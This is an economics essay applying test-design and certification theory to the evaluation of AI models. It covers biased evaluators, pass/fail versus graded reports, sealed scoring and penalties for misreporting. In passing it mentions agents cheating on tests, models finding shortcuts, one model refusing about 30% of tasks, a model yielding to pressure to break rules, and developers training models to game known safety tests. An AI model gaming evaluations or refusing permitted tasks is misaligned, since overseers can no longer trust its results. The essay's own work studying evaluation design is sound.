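The May 2024 version of Li and Xu's paper, titled *Falsifiable Test Design in Coordination Games*, studied opposed interests with only two states. In the "plum" state, the contractor gains from the job and the owner loses, and in the "lemon" state the reverse is true. The owner accepts only if he thinks the chance of a plum is no higher than some cut-off.

Let 30% of jobs be plums and let the owner's cut-off be 60%. A perfect test would be useless, because the contractor would propose only the plums and the owner would refuse them all. The best test passes every plum and also lets through a lemon with probability

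(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.29.

Of 100 jobs, all 30 plums and 20 of the 70 lemons pass. Plums make up 60% of the 50 passing jobs, just enough for the owner to accept them. If the contractor gains 1 from each plum and loses 1 on each lemon, it earns 30 − 20 = 10 per 100 jobs, compared with nothing under the perfect test.

The proportions resemble those of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor, who also mixed good cases with bad ones. Unlike the prosecutor, who needed a legal duty to report results that cleared the defendant, the contractor needs no such duty, because every failure is certainly a lemon and the contractor is glad to drop it.

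If more than 60% of jobs were plums to begin with, no test would help the contractor. The owner would already be unwilling, and a proposal from the contractor could only make him more suspicious that the job was a plum.

### What AI evaluators see

People who test AI models usually see much more than one bit. They often test *agents*, AI systems that use tools to carry out long tasks, and they keep a transcript of each attempt. According to the UK's AI Security Institute, a transcript typically contains the instructions, the agent's comments, its calls to tools and what the tools returned. The institute analysed almost 6,400 transcripts from recent testing exercises. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses AI models to search transcripts for cheating.

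An evaluator that reads this material and publishes only "pass" has made a binary report. If the evaluator can misreport and has a stake in the release, the second party should read "pass" as "the evaluator would prefer to release this model". Publishing a pass/fail verdict instead of a score does not give the evaluator the credibility of Li and Xu's binary test, and it gives less information to anyone who trusted the score.

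To get the theorem's test, somebody would have to withhold the transcripts and the raw score from the evaluator. The evaluator would lose a lot of useful information, because evaluations of AI agents often go wrong in ways that only the transcripts show. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks in τ-Bench Airline, an airline customer-service test. Some tasks had wrong database entries, for instance, and others had official answers that contradicted the airline policy the agent was supposed to follow. Across 13 models, the average share of tasks that an agent would get right five times in a row was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% after they removed the faulty tasks.

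These errors are especially worrying in tests for dangerous abilities, where a low score counts as good news. If the cut-off for concern had been 30%, the faulty test would have cleared the average model, which the corrected test would have flagged. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem from the UK institute's work, in which one model refused about 30% of its tasks, and a pass rate alone would count those refusals as a lack of ability.

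Kirgis and colleagues also point out that equal scores can hide different kinds of failure. A coding agent that fails because of a small syntax error gets the same mark as one that fails by deleting an entire branch of the code. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar τ-Bench scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often when simulated customers pressed the models to break the rules.

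The running example suggests that a small error rate is enough to remove a binary test's advantage. Suppose 5% of sealed tests are faulty and pass models at random, at the usual rate, and that an evaluator with the transcripts would catch every fault. The random passes have an average margin of zero, so the evaluator has to raise the cut-off to about 0.68 to keep the strict second party's agreement. Only 16% of models then pass, and the evaluator's gain falls from 0.16 to 0.126, almost exactly what it would get by reading everything and making a binary report. With a slightly higher fault rate, the evaluator would do better to read the transcripts.

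### Keeping the score from the evaluator

Weapons inspectors have worked on this problem for decades, though for reasons of secrecy. An inspector has to check that an object is a real warhead without learning how it is built. MacArthur's *Attribute Verification and Information Barriers* describes a system from the Los Alamos laboratory that measures plutonium inside a sealed unit, compares the measurement with a threshold, and shows the inspector only a green or a red light. MacArthur's advice on protecting data is "never to acquire that data in the first place", which could also summarize Corollary 1.

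The inspector then has to trust the box. Philippe and Glaser (2014) note that someone who cannot see the measurements will struggle to be certain that nobody has tricked the procedure. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, explain that a barrier moves the burden of proof from the warhead to the barrier. A digital barrier may contain millions of components too small for X-ray inspection, so they built an analog one from about 500 large, ordinary electronic parts, only 15 of which carry the sensitive signal. Software that tests an AI agent over thousands of steps is unlikely to be that simple.

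The AI equivalent would be an automated scorer that runs the test, compares the score with the cut-off and shows the evaluator only "pass" or "fail". Secure hardware can already do something close to this. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype in which the developer loads an encrypted model, and the auditor loads encrypted test questions, into a sealed part of a computer. The sealed part runs the test, outputs a single overall result, and signs a statement tying the result to that exact model and test.

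Their prototype ran on ordinary processors and was about 100 times slower than a graphics processor, and users still have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. The small model they tested scored 51.4% on a multiple-choice exam, or 57.4% if they left out answers that the software couldn't parse. With a pass mark of 55%, the verdict would have depended on whether they counted those answers, and anyone who saw only the verdict would not have known that.

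Larger trials have followed. Google DeepMind (2026) announced "double-blind" evaluations in August. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes how two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside sealed graphics processors. The evaluators could not see the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), and Google could not see the prompts or responses. However, the evaluators were not limited to one bit, so this was not a binary test in Li and Xu's sense.

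Evaluators can recover some of the lost diagnosis. MacArthur's system has an "open" mode, in which inspectors can watch all the data while the system measures unclassified material. AI evaluators could likewise debug a test on public models, with the transcripts open, and seal the test only for the model awaiting release. This would catch broken databases and wrong answer keys, but not a shortcut that only the new model is capable enough to find. Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators cannot foresee all such shortcuts.

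An AI scanner could also look for faults inside the sealed unit. Mohl and colleagues built scanners for four kinds of flaw, including broken tools and access to the answers. If a scanner catches half of the flawed transcripts, it has to scan about 120 transcripts without flagging any to rule out a flaw rate of 5% or more with 95% confidence, since (1 − 0.05 × 0.5)¹²⁰ is just under 0.05. But their scanners missed some flaws, and performance varied a lot between tests, so someone would still need to read transcripts to learn whether a scanner works on a new test.

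The evaluator could instead open the transcripts after it has made its report, when seeing a near miss can no longer tempt it to misreport. But it may then discover that a test was faulty only after the test has let a dangerous model through. And if it can withdraw a "fail" after finding a fault, it will again be tempted, this time to look hardest for faults in the tests of models it wanted to release.

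Another arrangement is for one team to run the test and read everything, while a different person, who sees only pass or fail, signs the report. Little diagnosis is lost, because the testers can still repair faulty tasks. However, the testers must not share the signatory's interest in release. If they do, they will report "pass" to the signatory for every model they want released, and the arrangement will be no better than a pass/fail report. Ordinary office conversation could have the same effect by letting the signatory know about near misses.

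All of these arrangements can remove the reason for having only two grades. A sealed unit that signs its result can send it straight to the second party, and so can testers with no stake in the release, which leaves the evaluator no opportunity to lie. In the running example, the same arrangements could allow an honest three-grade test, which is worth 0.20 to the evaluator, compared with 0.16 for pass/fail. Pass/fail is still the better choice if the finer result is secret, as it is for a warhead, or if the evaluator can prove which test it ran but not what the test found.

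## The evaluator's interests and whom the result serves

Hiding the score from the evaluator does not help if the evaluator gains from every release, perhaps because the developer pays it a bonus for each model that ships. Li and Xu rule this out by assuming that the evaluator loses from release in some states.

An evaluator that gains from every release is *captured*. Like the prosecutor with no duty of honesty, it reports the favourable result every time, so replacing its graded scores with a pass/fail test doesn't make its reports more believable.

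### How much bias a pass/fail test can bear

Capture is a matter of degree. Suppose release is worth θ + b to the evaluator instead of θ. The number b is its *bias*, the amount it gains from a release beyond what the safety margin warrants. With a cut-off at t, the failing models have margins spread evenly from −1 to t, so they average (t − 1)/2. A "fail" is credible only if the evaluator would not gain by releasing such a model:

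(t − 1)/2 + b ≤ 0, which means t ≤ 1 − 2b.

Each 0.1 increase in bias lowers the highest credible cut-off by 0.2. The cut-off of 0.6 is therefore credible for a bias of up to 0.2. At a bias of 1, the highest credible cut-off is −1, which every model passes, so no credible cut-off is informative.

The test stops being useful well before that point, as the evaluator's best choice at each level of bias shows.

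| Bias b | Highest credible cut-off | Cut-off the evaluator chooses | Who agrees | Released, per 100 models | Average margin of those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.6 | Lenient and strict | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Lenient and strict | 20 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.2 | Lenient only | 30 | 0.4 |
| 0.6 | −0.2 | −0.2 | Lenient only | 30 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | None helps | Nobody | 0 | – |
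| 1 | −1 | None helps | Nobody | 0 | – |

The chosen cut-off falls from 0.6 to −0.2 as soon as the bias exceeds 0.2. Above that level, no credible cut-off can satisfy a strict second party, so the evaluator designs the test for the lenient type alone. It passes as many models as that type will tolerate, including some with negative margins. The models that pass have an average margin of exactly 0.4, the lowest the lenient type will accept, so that type gains nothing.

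An evaluator with a bias of 0.3 would do worse if it saw the exact margin. It would pass every model above −0.3, and the average margin of those models would be 0.35, so even a lenient second party would refuse to release them. An evaluator with a bias of 0.8 loses from releasing the worst models, and it can credibly fail those below −0.6. But the models that pass have an average margin of only 0.2, so nobody agrees to release them.

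All of this assumes that the second party knows b. Suppose instead that it thinks the evaluator is probably unbiased but may be captured. A captured evaluator passes everything, so a strict second party that trusts it loses 0.8 per model tested. With an unbiased evaluator, a strict second party gains at most 0.01 per model tested, from a cut-off at 0.8 that 10% of models pass. It should therefore ignore every pass, even if the evaluator is in fact unbiased, once the chance of capture exceeds 0.01 ÷ 0.81, or about 1.2%. A lenient second party can tolerate a chance of about 18%.

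### Removing the bias or offsetting it

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may have conflicts of interest when developers pay them or buy other services from them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that an auditor's pay not depend on its findings, and that rules restrict its sale of other services to the companies it audits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators should keep full editorial control and could have legal protection, since an evaluator that fears a lawsuit may test less or soften its conclusions. In the running example, these measures would all bring b closer to zero.

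A fixed fee does not give the evaluator a reason to dislike bad releases. An evaluator with no stake at all gets the same payoff whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie, even about an exact score. Perfect independence would therefore be an argument for graded scores over pass/fail results. But the argument is fragile, because even a faint hope of another contract would be enough for such an evaluator to start passing every model.

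The alternative is to penalize the evaluator for releasing bad models. By Li and Xu's Corollary 2, an evaluator can gain when somebody lowers its payoff from releasing the models it would have dropped anyway. For example, an evaluator with a bias of 0.3 and a cut-off of 0.6 would gain 0.1 on average by releasing a failed model, so nobody believes its passes. Suppose it must instead pay a fine of 0.16 whenever a released model turns out to have a negative margin. Five in eight failing models do, so the expected fine for releasing one is 0.1, which is just enough to make a "fail" credible.

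The strict second party now accepts passes again, and the evaluator earns 0.2 × (0.8 + 0.3) = 0.22. Without the fine, it would earn 0.6 × (0.4 + 0.3) × ½ = 0.21. The evaluator never releases a model with a negative margin, so it never pays the fine and would agree to it voluntarily. For an evaluator with a bias of 1, the fine would have to be eight times as large to make a "fail" credible at the same cut-off. Someone would also have to show after release that the margin was negative, which could be hard if the harm is slow or has several causes.

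Coarse results may also make an evaluator harder to bribe. Pollrich and Wagner (2013), in *Informational opacity and honest certification*, study a certifier that producers can bribe and that loses its future business if consumers catch it. Suppose half of all products are good, worth 1, and the rest are worthless. If the certifier reveals quality exactly, a bad producer would pay up to 1 for the good certificate. If the certifier instead gives the top certificate to a random half of the good products and a second certificate to everything else, products with the second certificate are worth ⅓ on average, so a bad producer would pay at most ⅔ for the top one. The certifier then has less to gain from a bribe and may stay honest when it otherwise would not.

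This is weak support for pass/fail tests, though. Products in the model have only two possible qualities, so exact disclosure already has two results, and "coarser" means noisier. When quality varies continuously, a pass/fail cut-off can make bribery more tempting for a producer just below it, because a pass may be worth much more than one extra point on a fine scale.

### An evaluator that wants to block too much

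An evaluator can also be biased against a model. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) warns that bodies set up to assess AI systems independently can have political or ideological conflicts of interest as well as financial ones. Disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but political and ideological ones are harder to identify and contain. An evaluator that disapproves of a developer, or of AI in general, may want to stop models that the second party would welcome.

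In the running example, this evaluator has a negative b. Its fail results are credible at any cut-off, and its pass results are more convincing than an unbiased evaluator's. With a bias of −0.6, it wants to release only models with margins above 0.6, so it would apply that cut-off even if it could see every margin. Nobody would need to hide the transcripts from it. A second party that can choose its evaluator might therefore prefer a somewhat overcautious one to an elaborate system for hiding the transcripts from an unbiased one.

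If the evaluator is much more cautious than that, the second party starts to do worse. With a bias of −0.9, the evaluator passes only the 5% of models with margins above 0.9. The second party's expected gain, averaged over the two types, falls from 0.04 to 0.0175. A lenient second party would want to release 30% of models, but it can't tell which of the failed models are good, and their average margin is −0.05.

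The two biases also harm different parties. An evaluator that is too keen on release loses credibility, which gives it a reason to restrain itself or accept a fine. An overcautious evaluator keeps its credibility, and its bias harms the developer and those who would have benefited from the model.

### Optimal for whom?

Li and Xu's theorem identifies the best test for the evaluator in the evaluator's preferred equilibrium, but the second party might prefer a different test. The following table shows the second party's gain, averaged over the lenient and strict types, when the evaluator is again unbiased.

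| What the second party hears | Evaluator's gain | Second party's gain | Released, per 100 models | Average margin of those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The exact margin, honestly | 0.15 | 0.05 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Three grades, honestly | 0.20 | 0.04 | 30 | 0.67 |
| Pass or fail, from the best binary test | 0.16 | 0.04 | 20 | 0.8 |
| Pass or fail, from an evaluator that saw the margin | 0.125 | 0.025 | 25 | 0.5 |

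The second party would do best if it saw the exact margin, but the evaluator would then do slightly worse than with the binary test.

A duty of honest reporting does not help the second party if the evaluator still designs the test. The evaluator would switch to the three-grade test and gain another 0.04, while the second party would still get 0.04. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example similarly gained nothing from the prosecutor's honest but carefully designed investigation.

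The second party's 0.04 also comes entirely from the lenient type, which gains 0.08 while the strict type gains nothing. The lenient type benefits because the evaluator doesn't know which type it faces and sets the cut-off high enough for a strict one. If the evaluator knew it faced a lenient second party, it would lower the cut-off to 0, and the lenient type's gain would fall to 0.05, while the strict type would still gain nothing. Publishing the standard therefore raises the evaluator's gain from 0.16 to 0.205 but lowers the second party's from 0.04 to 0.025, which complicates the earlier case for publishing it.

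The second party can avoid this loss by setting the cut-off itself. The lenient type gains 0.09 if it refuses any model that has not passed a test with a cut-off at 0.4, and the strict type gains 0.01 if it insists on 0.8. By the recommendation principle, neither would gain more from seeing the exact margin, so the second party loses nothing from the pass/fail format as long as it sets the cut-off. However, a higher cut-off is credible only if the bias is smaller. By the formula above, a cut-off at 0.8 requires b to be at most 0.1.

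DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, find that simple pass/fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose what information buyers receive, but that a social planner would set a higher standard for passing. The popularity of pass/fail tests is therefore not evidence that their passing standard is set at the right level.

Better communication between the evaluator and the second party can harm people who have no say in the decision, even when both parties consent to it. Suppose every release, whichever model it is, harms outsiders by 0.5. If a unit of gain to the evaluator counts the same as a unit of harm to the public, everyone's gains and losses add up to 0.10 for the binary test and 0.09 for the honest three-grade test. The evaluator prefers the three-grade test and the second party is indifferent, but outsiders bear the harm from ten more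 releases per 100 models.

If outsiders care mainly about how safe the released models are, the binary test does well. It leads to as many releases as exact disclosure, and the released models have a higher average margin because the cut-off at 0.6 keeps a lenient second party from releasing models with margins between 0.4 and 0.6. This comparison assumes that the two types of second party are equally likely. If three in four were strict, exact disclosure would lead to only 15 releases per 100 models, while the binary test would still lead to 20.

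### A certifier that profits from vagueness

Many certifiers that nobody suspects of lying also give only a pass or a fail. Economists' explanations for this lead to different advice. In the models that follow, unlike in Li and Xu's, applicants already know their own quality, and the certifier follows its announced reporting rule.

Lizzeri (1999), in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*, considers a monopoly certifier that chooses what to reveal to maximise its profit. He finds that the certifier may reveal only whether quality exceeds a minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

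Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, buyers pay the average quality they expect, and the goods are worth nothing to their sellers. The certifier gives almost everyone the same certificate. Buyers then pay about 0.5 for a certified good and assume that an uncertified one is worthless, so every seller will pay a fee of nearly 0.5 to be certified. If the certifier instead revealed quality exactly and charged everyone the same fee, its most profitable fee would be 0.25. Only the top half of sellers would pay it, so the certifier would earn 0.125 averaged over all sellers, instead of nearly 0.5.

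A certifier restricted to a flat fee has to group good sellers with bad ones so that all are willing to pay. Pollrich and Strausz (2023), in *The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, show that a certifier that can charge more for better certificates earns the same maximum profit while revealing everything.

After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, regulators proposed flat, upfront fees to stop credit-rating agencies from inflating their ratings. The advice that AI auditors' pay shouldn't depend on their findings has the same purpose. Pollrich and Strausz leave dishonest certifiers out of their model, so they give no reason to abandon that advice, but they suggest that a flat fee can make reports vaguer if the certifier also chooses the format.

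Lizzeri's certifier is vague because it profits from being vague, so a regulator could improve matters by requiring exact scores. The regulator could also encourage competition, which Lizzeri finds can lead to full disclosure. Requiring exact scores from Li and Xu's evaluator would not help, because the evaluator would make up the scores.

### Drawing in reluctant applicants

*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) shows that a certifier that only wants to inform the public may also prefer coarse grades. The explanation depends on certification being voluntary and costly to apply for. A mediocre firm won't pay for a certificate that shows it is mediocre, but it may pay for a "pass" that better firms also receive.

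In one of their examples, quality is again spread evenly from 0 to 1, and applying takes a firm time and trouble worth 0.4. The certifier tries to minimise the average squared error in the public's estimates of quality.

- With exact grades, only firms above 0.8 apply. The average squared error is about 0.043.
- With a pass mark of 0.5, the top half apply. The error falls to about 0.021, because the public learns something about many more firms.
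- With a plain "pass" between 0.4 and 0.8 and exact grades above that, the top 60% apply. The error falls to about 0.011.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen call the last scheme "honors" grading, and prove that the best choice in their model is always either honors or pass/fail. Pass/fail can be better when applying is expensive and most firms are of low quality.

If firms must take part, the reason for coarse grades disappears and exact grades are best. The labels Harbaugh and Rasmusen examined fit this pattern. Only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels in OECD countries gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels, a small sample, gave fine or exact grades. In the United States, the voluntary Energy Star label shows only that a product met a standard, while the mandatory EnergyGuide label gives figures for energy use and cost. The Federal Trade Commission considered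 replacing those figures with stars, but concluded from its own tests and other evidence that consumers learned most from exact costs.

If AI developers can decline to be tested, coarse grades may bring in some that would otherwise stay away, even when everyone trusts the evaluator. If testing is compulsory and the evaluator is honest, Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument favours publishing the score. Compulsory testing doesn't solve the problem Li and Xu describe, because an evaluator can misreport a compulsory test as easily as a voluntary one.

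Whitmeyer (2026), in *Labels*, gives another reason for some coarseness: it reduces the effort and money people spend to earn better labels. Each step on the scale has to require enough of both to stop those below from imitating those above, and everyone higher up has to spend that amount too. Removing the lowest steps therefore reduces spending for almost everybody, while the public loses little information because the applicants it can no longer tell apart were nearly the same. Under some conditions, the best scheme is a single label for the bottom group that takes no effort or money to get, and exact grades for everyone above it.

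Harbaugh and Rasmusen's honors scheme and Whitmeyer's both divide the top of the scale into fine grades. Nobody would believe fine grades in that range if Li and Xu's evaluator reported them.

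## When misreporting is costly, limited or checkable

In Li and Xu's model, the evaluator can misreport "at no cost and subject to no restrictions". Few real evaluators have that much freedom. A laboratory may send some results straight to the regulator, outsiders may notice if every model gets a top grade, a false report may lead to a fine, and the evaluator may be able to prove some of its findings. Each of these weakens premise 3 and can make a third grade believable again in the running example.

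### When the evaluator controls only some reports

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a report that is honest with some probability. Otherwise, whoever commissioned the report chooses its contents, and the audience can't tell which happened.

In the paper's main example, a head of state wants a firm to invest in her country and commissions a report from the central bank. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. The firm makes a large investment (2) if it thinks the chance of a good economy is at least 3/4, a small one (1) if the chance is between 1/4 and 3/4, and none if it is lower.

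If the bank is always independent, the leader does best with a report that is "good" in three quarters of good economies and one quarter of bad ones. The firm then invests 2 after "good" and 1 after "bad", for an average of 1.5.

Suppose the bank is independent only two times in three, and the leader writes "good" whenever she controls the report. The blurred report no longer persuades the firm to make a large investment, so she does best to commission a perfectly accurate one. Of every 12 economies, 6 are good, and all of them get a "good" report. Of the 6 bad ones, 4 get an honest "bad" and 2 get a false "good". Six of the 8 "good" reports are therefore true, which is exactly the 3/4 the firm needs to invest 2. It does so in 8 of the 12 cases, for an average investment of 1.33.

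If independence drops even slightly below two in three, no report can persuade the firm to make the large investment. The leader does best by saying nothing, the firm invests 1, and her payoff falls abruptly from 1.33 to 1. Lipnowski and colleagues prove that whenever the two sides' interests conflict, such a sudden drop occurs for some starting belief and some level of independence. It rarely occurs just below full independence.

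The firm's expected profit rises from 1/4 when the bank is always independent to 1/3 when it is independent two-thirds of the time, because the leader has to commission a more accurate report to be believed at all. When the bank is independent between 2/3 and 3/4 of the time, the leader's best report has three grades, whereas two are enough if the bank is always independent.

The same approach works in the running example. Suppose the second party sees the three-grade result directly nine times in ten, and the evaluator writes the report otherwise. With the old cuts at 0.2 and 0.6, one in ten middle-grade models gets a "top". The average margin behind a "top" falls from 0.8 to about 0.76, so the strict type refuses and the evaluator earns 0.12 instead of 0.20.

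The evaluator can recover most of this loss by moving the cuts to 0.28 and 0.68. Then 16% of models earn a "top" honestly and another 2% get one through misreporting. These models together average exactly 0.8, so both types accept them. The lenient type also accepts the models reported as "middle", and the evaluator gets about 0.187. The second party gains 0.043, slightly more than the 0.04 it gets from either the fully honest three-grade test or the binary test.

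Even if the evaluator controls half the reports, a three-grade test with cuts near 0.54 and 0.69 earns it about 0.166. Its payoff doesn't drop suddenly, because this evaluator dislikes bad releases and can always use a pass/fail test worth 0.16. A captured evaluator has no such fallback. Once the chance of capture exceeds the limits in the previous section, the second party ignores every pass, causing a sudden drop like the leader's.

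### When outsiders can count the grades

A university that publishes its grade distribution can't secretly give every student an A. Lin and Liu build a model on this observation. Their sender isn't bound to any test, and others see what share of cases gets each grade but not how she grades a particular case. She can therefore cheat only by swapping grades between cases. A grading policy is *credible* if no swap, or longer chain of swaps, makes her better off.

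The used-car dealer described earlier fails this test because he would rather keep a good car than a bad one. Lin and Liu contrast him with a school that passes all its strong students and enough weak ones that employers are just willing to hire anyone who passes. The school gains 2 when a strong student is hired and 1 when a weak one is. It has no reason to cheat, because passing one more weak student would mean failing a strong one, for a net loss of 1.

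Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor gains the same from every conviction, so swapping reports between defendants doesn't help or hurt him. If the judge could see how often his investigations come out "incriminating", he could get his 60 convictions per 100 defendants without a legal duty to report honestly. But he would be honest only because he is indifferent, and a small bribe from one defendant would be enough to make him misreport.

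In the running example, a model with a margin of 0.7 deserves a "top" and one with 0.5 deserves a "middle". Honest grades earn the evaluator 0.7 + 0.5 × ½ = 0.95, while swapping them would earn it 0.5 + 0.7 × ½ = 0.85. The honest three-grade test is therefore credible, and the evaluator gets its full 0.20. Lin and Liu show more generally that if the sender values a higher response more in better cases, any policy that gives better cases higher grades is credible.

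Counting grades also works when the evaluator is biased. A bias of b adds 1.5b to both totals above, so it doesn't affect the comparison. With a bias of 0.3, no believable pass/fail test could satisfy a strict second party, but a published grade count could.

Counting requires many cases, and an evaluator might test only five frontier models in a year. On average one of the five has a margin above 0.6, but 33% of the time none does, and 26% of the time at least two do. An evaluator that awards two top grades may be lying, or may have tested two models that deserve them. If outsiders insist on exactly one, the top grade will sometimes go to the best of five poor models. Lin and Liu show that quotas like this come close to their main model only when the sample is large. Outsiders also have to know the right shares, which is hard when each generation of models differs from the last.

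### When a larger lie costs more

The property website Redfin labelled a home "hot" if it had at least a 70% chance of an accepted offer within two weeks. In *Costly miscalibration*, Guo and Shmaya (2021) followed 2,150 hot homes in one American county and found that 53.1% had an accepted offer in that time. In their model, a seller faces a penalty that grows with the gap between the probability the seller states for an outcome and how often that outcome happens. The penalty also grows with an intensity λ, which could reflect damage to the seller's reputation or how easily outsiders can collect the data.

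Suppose 25 of 100 products are good, and a buyer gains 1 from a good one and loses 1 from a bad one. The seller wants to sell everything. It recommends 50 products, including all the good ones, and truthfully says that each has an even chance of being good, which leaves the buyer indifferent between buying and not buying. Each extra bad product the seller recommends might bring a sale, but it also makes the claim less accurate, which costs the seller λ/2. The seller therefore stays honest if the buyer accepts recommendations with probability at most λ/2. If λ is 0, the buyer never buys. If λ is 1, he buys half the time. If λ is 2 or more, he always buys, and the seller does as well as if it were bound to be honest.

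Guo and Shmaya prove that, for a broad class of cost measures, the seller needs only two messages, however high the cost of lying. Even an honest seller would need only two, because the buyer has a known standard and makes a yes/no choice. This reason differs from the one in Li and Xu's theorem.

In the running example, where the standard is unknown, a penalty for lying can restore the third grade. An evaluator that sees only the grade gains 0.4 × ½ = 0.2 by reporting a middle-grade model as "top", so an expected penalty of 0.2 for each false report is enough to make all three grades credible. If an audit catches only one false report in ten, the penalty for each one caught has to be 2, which is twice what the evaluator could gain from releasing the safest possible model.

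A smaller penalty still helps if the strict type accepts only some of the models reported as "top", as Guo and Shmaya's buyer does. The strict type is willing to do this because it is indifferent between accepting and rejecting when the average margin is 0.8. With an expected penalty of 0.15, it can accept 75% of those models without tempting the evaluator to lie, and the evaluator earns 0.18. If the expected penalty is below 0.1, the evaluator does better with the pass/fail test.

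Exact scores are harder to protect. Suppose the penalty is proportional to the exaggeration, and the second party believes every score. The evaluator then needs to exaggerate a margin of 0.79 by only 0.01 to win over the strict type, which is worth 0.79 × ½ = 0.395 to the evaluator. Deterring this lie would take a penalty of almost 40 per unit of exaggeration, and a margin of 0.799 would need one of almost 400. With three grades, the smallest possible lie moves a model from a group averaging 0.4 to one averaging 0.8, and a penalty of 0.5 per unit is enough. So coarse grades can be useful even when lying is penalized, because they rule out small lies. Similarly, Guo and Shmaya find that when the penalty for lying is low, the seller in their model uses claims that are further apart, so that a false one is penalized more. They suggest this may be why Airbnb sets such extreme standards for its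 "superhosts", who must cancel less than 1% of bookings.

In *Bayesian Persuasion with Costly Messages*, Nguyen and Tan (2019) consider a sender much like Li and Xu's, who designs a test publicly and sees the result privately, but who bears a cost that depends on the result and the message. They give conditions under which the sender reveals everything it has learned. The sender's lack of commitment then means that it bears the cost of sending messages the receiver will believe.

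A penalty for false statements doesn't deter an evaluator from misleading people with true ones. "The model failed most of the dangerous tasks" may be accurate but misleading if the model refused to attempt them. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, call a message deceptive if it leaves the receiver with a belief that doesn't fit the facts. *Truth and Deception* (2026) considers separate costs for lying and for deceiving, and finds that the sender reveals everything only if lying costs are small or deception costs are large. Harsher penalties for false statements therefore don't always make reports more informative. California's SB 53 covers both false and misleading statements.

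### When the evaluator can prove what it found

Suppose five sellers have goods worth 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each seller can prove what their good is worth or stay silent, but can't fake a proof. Buyers pay what they expect a good to be worth on average.

If every seller stayed silent, buyers would pay 3, so the owners of the goods worth 4 and 5 would prove their value. The remaining goods are worth 2 on average, so the owner of the good worth 3 proves its value too. That lowers the average to 1.5, and the owner of the good worth 2 does the same. This process, which economists call *unravelling*, lets buyers infer that a silent seller has the good worth 1, even without a rule that requires disclosure.

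Titova and Zhang (2025), in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*, point out that unravelling can stop early when the receiver has only a few options. If the decision is yes or no, the owner of an excellent good may not mind having it grouped with mediocre ones, as long as the buyer still says yes.

This helps the evaluator in the running example. Suppose it has seen the exact margin and can prove any true statement about it, including a vague one. It can prove "at least 0.6" for a model at 0.7 but not for one at 0.5. If it makes this statement about every model above 0.6, those models average 0.8 and both types accept. If it proves "at least 0.2" for the models between 0.2 and 0.6, they average 0.4 and the lenient type accepts. The evaluator earns 0.20, the same as under a duty of honest reporting, without anyone having to hide the transcripts from it.

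A more sceptical second party could read "at least 0.6" as meaning exactly 0.6, and the evaluator would then have to prove the exact margin to persuade a strict type. As the previous section showed, this is better for the second party and worse for the evaluator. Verifiable findings can therefore support either three grades or a full score, depending on how sceptical the second party is.

Partial proof can discourage demanding tests if the evaluator also chooses its test in secret. In an example from *Covert learning and disclosure*, the evaluator and receiver both start with a 25% belief that some fact is true. The evaluator gains 1 if she raises the receiver's belief to at least 40%, and 3 if she raises it to at least 80%. She can prove only that the chance is at least 50%. She could run a demanding test that sometimes leaves her 80% sure, but a laxer test would earn the same certificate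 more often. The receiver knows this, so the certificate raises his belief to exactly 50%. She obtains it half the time and earns 0.5 on average.

If a second certificate is added for findings of at least 90%, the sender aims for that one instead. She obtains it only 28% of the time, but each one is worth 3, so she earns 0.83 on average. The finer grade is valuable because the receiver can check it, although he still values each certificate at the lowest finding that would earn it. The receiver does best when the sender can prove only complete certainty, because she then has to learn the truth to be believed at all.

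Unravelling also fails if there are innocent reasons for silence. The 2024 version of *Covert learning and disclosure* lists disclosure costs and doubt about what the sender can disclose. Suppose half of the five sellers' goods at each value come without any means of proof. Silent goods then sell for about 2.57, so owners who could prove their goods are worth 1 or 2 gain by staying silent. An AI evaluator may have good reason to withhold details of a biological-weapons test, and an evaluator with a bad result can give the same reason.

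A more basic problem is that dangerous-capability tests can usually prove danger more easily than safety. One transcript can show that a model is able to plan an attack, but no number of transcripts can show that it isn't. An evaluator that wants the model released will withhold a damaging transcript, and honest evaluators have no conclusive evidence to distinguish themselves, so unravelling doesn't start.

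Sometimes the party being tested does the cheating. *Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) uses the example of car makers whose software lowered emissions only during official tests. If the cheating is hidden, the regulator's best test needs just two results, "approve" and "reject", with a stricter standard than the one the regulator cares about. If the regulator can see how much cheating took place, it does better with more than two results. Each favourable result then means less as cheating increases, and the extra grades let the regulator stop approving one grade at a time. A developer that trains a model to do well on a known safety test is in a similar position to the car maker, and finer grades are useful there too once somebody can detect the manipulation.

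### Substitutes for trust

Evaluators can adopt several practical measures that limit lying, but each one stops only certain lies.

| Measure | Lie it prevents | Lie it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold registered in advance | Moving the pass mark after seeing the score | Misstating the score |
| Timestamped test plan | Claiming that a later plan came first | Not following the plan, or registering several and showing one |
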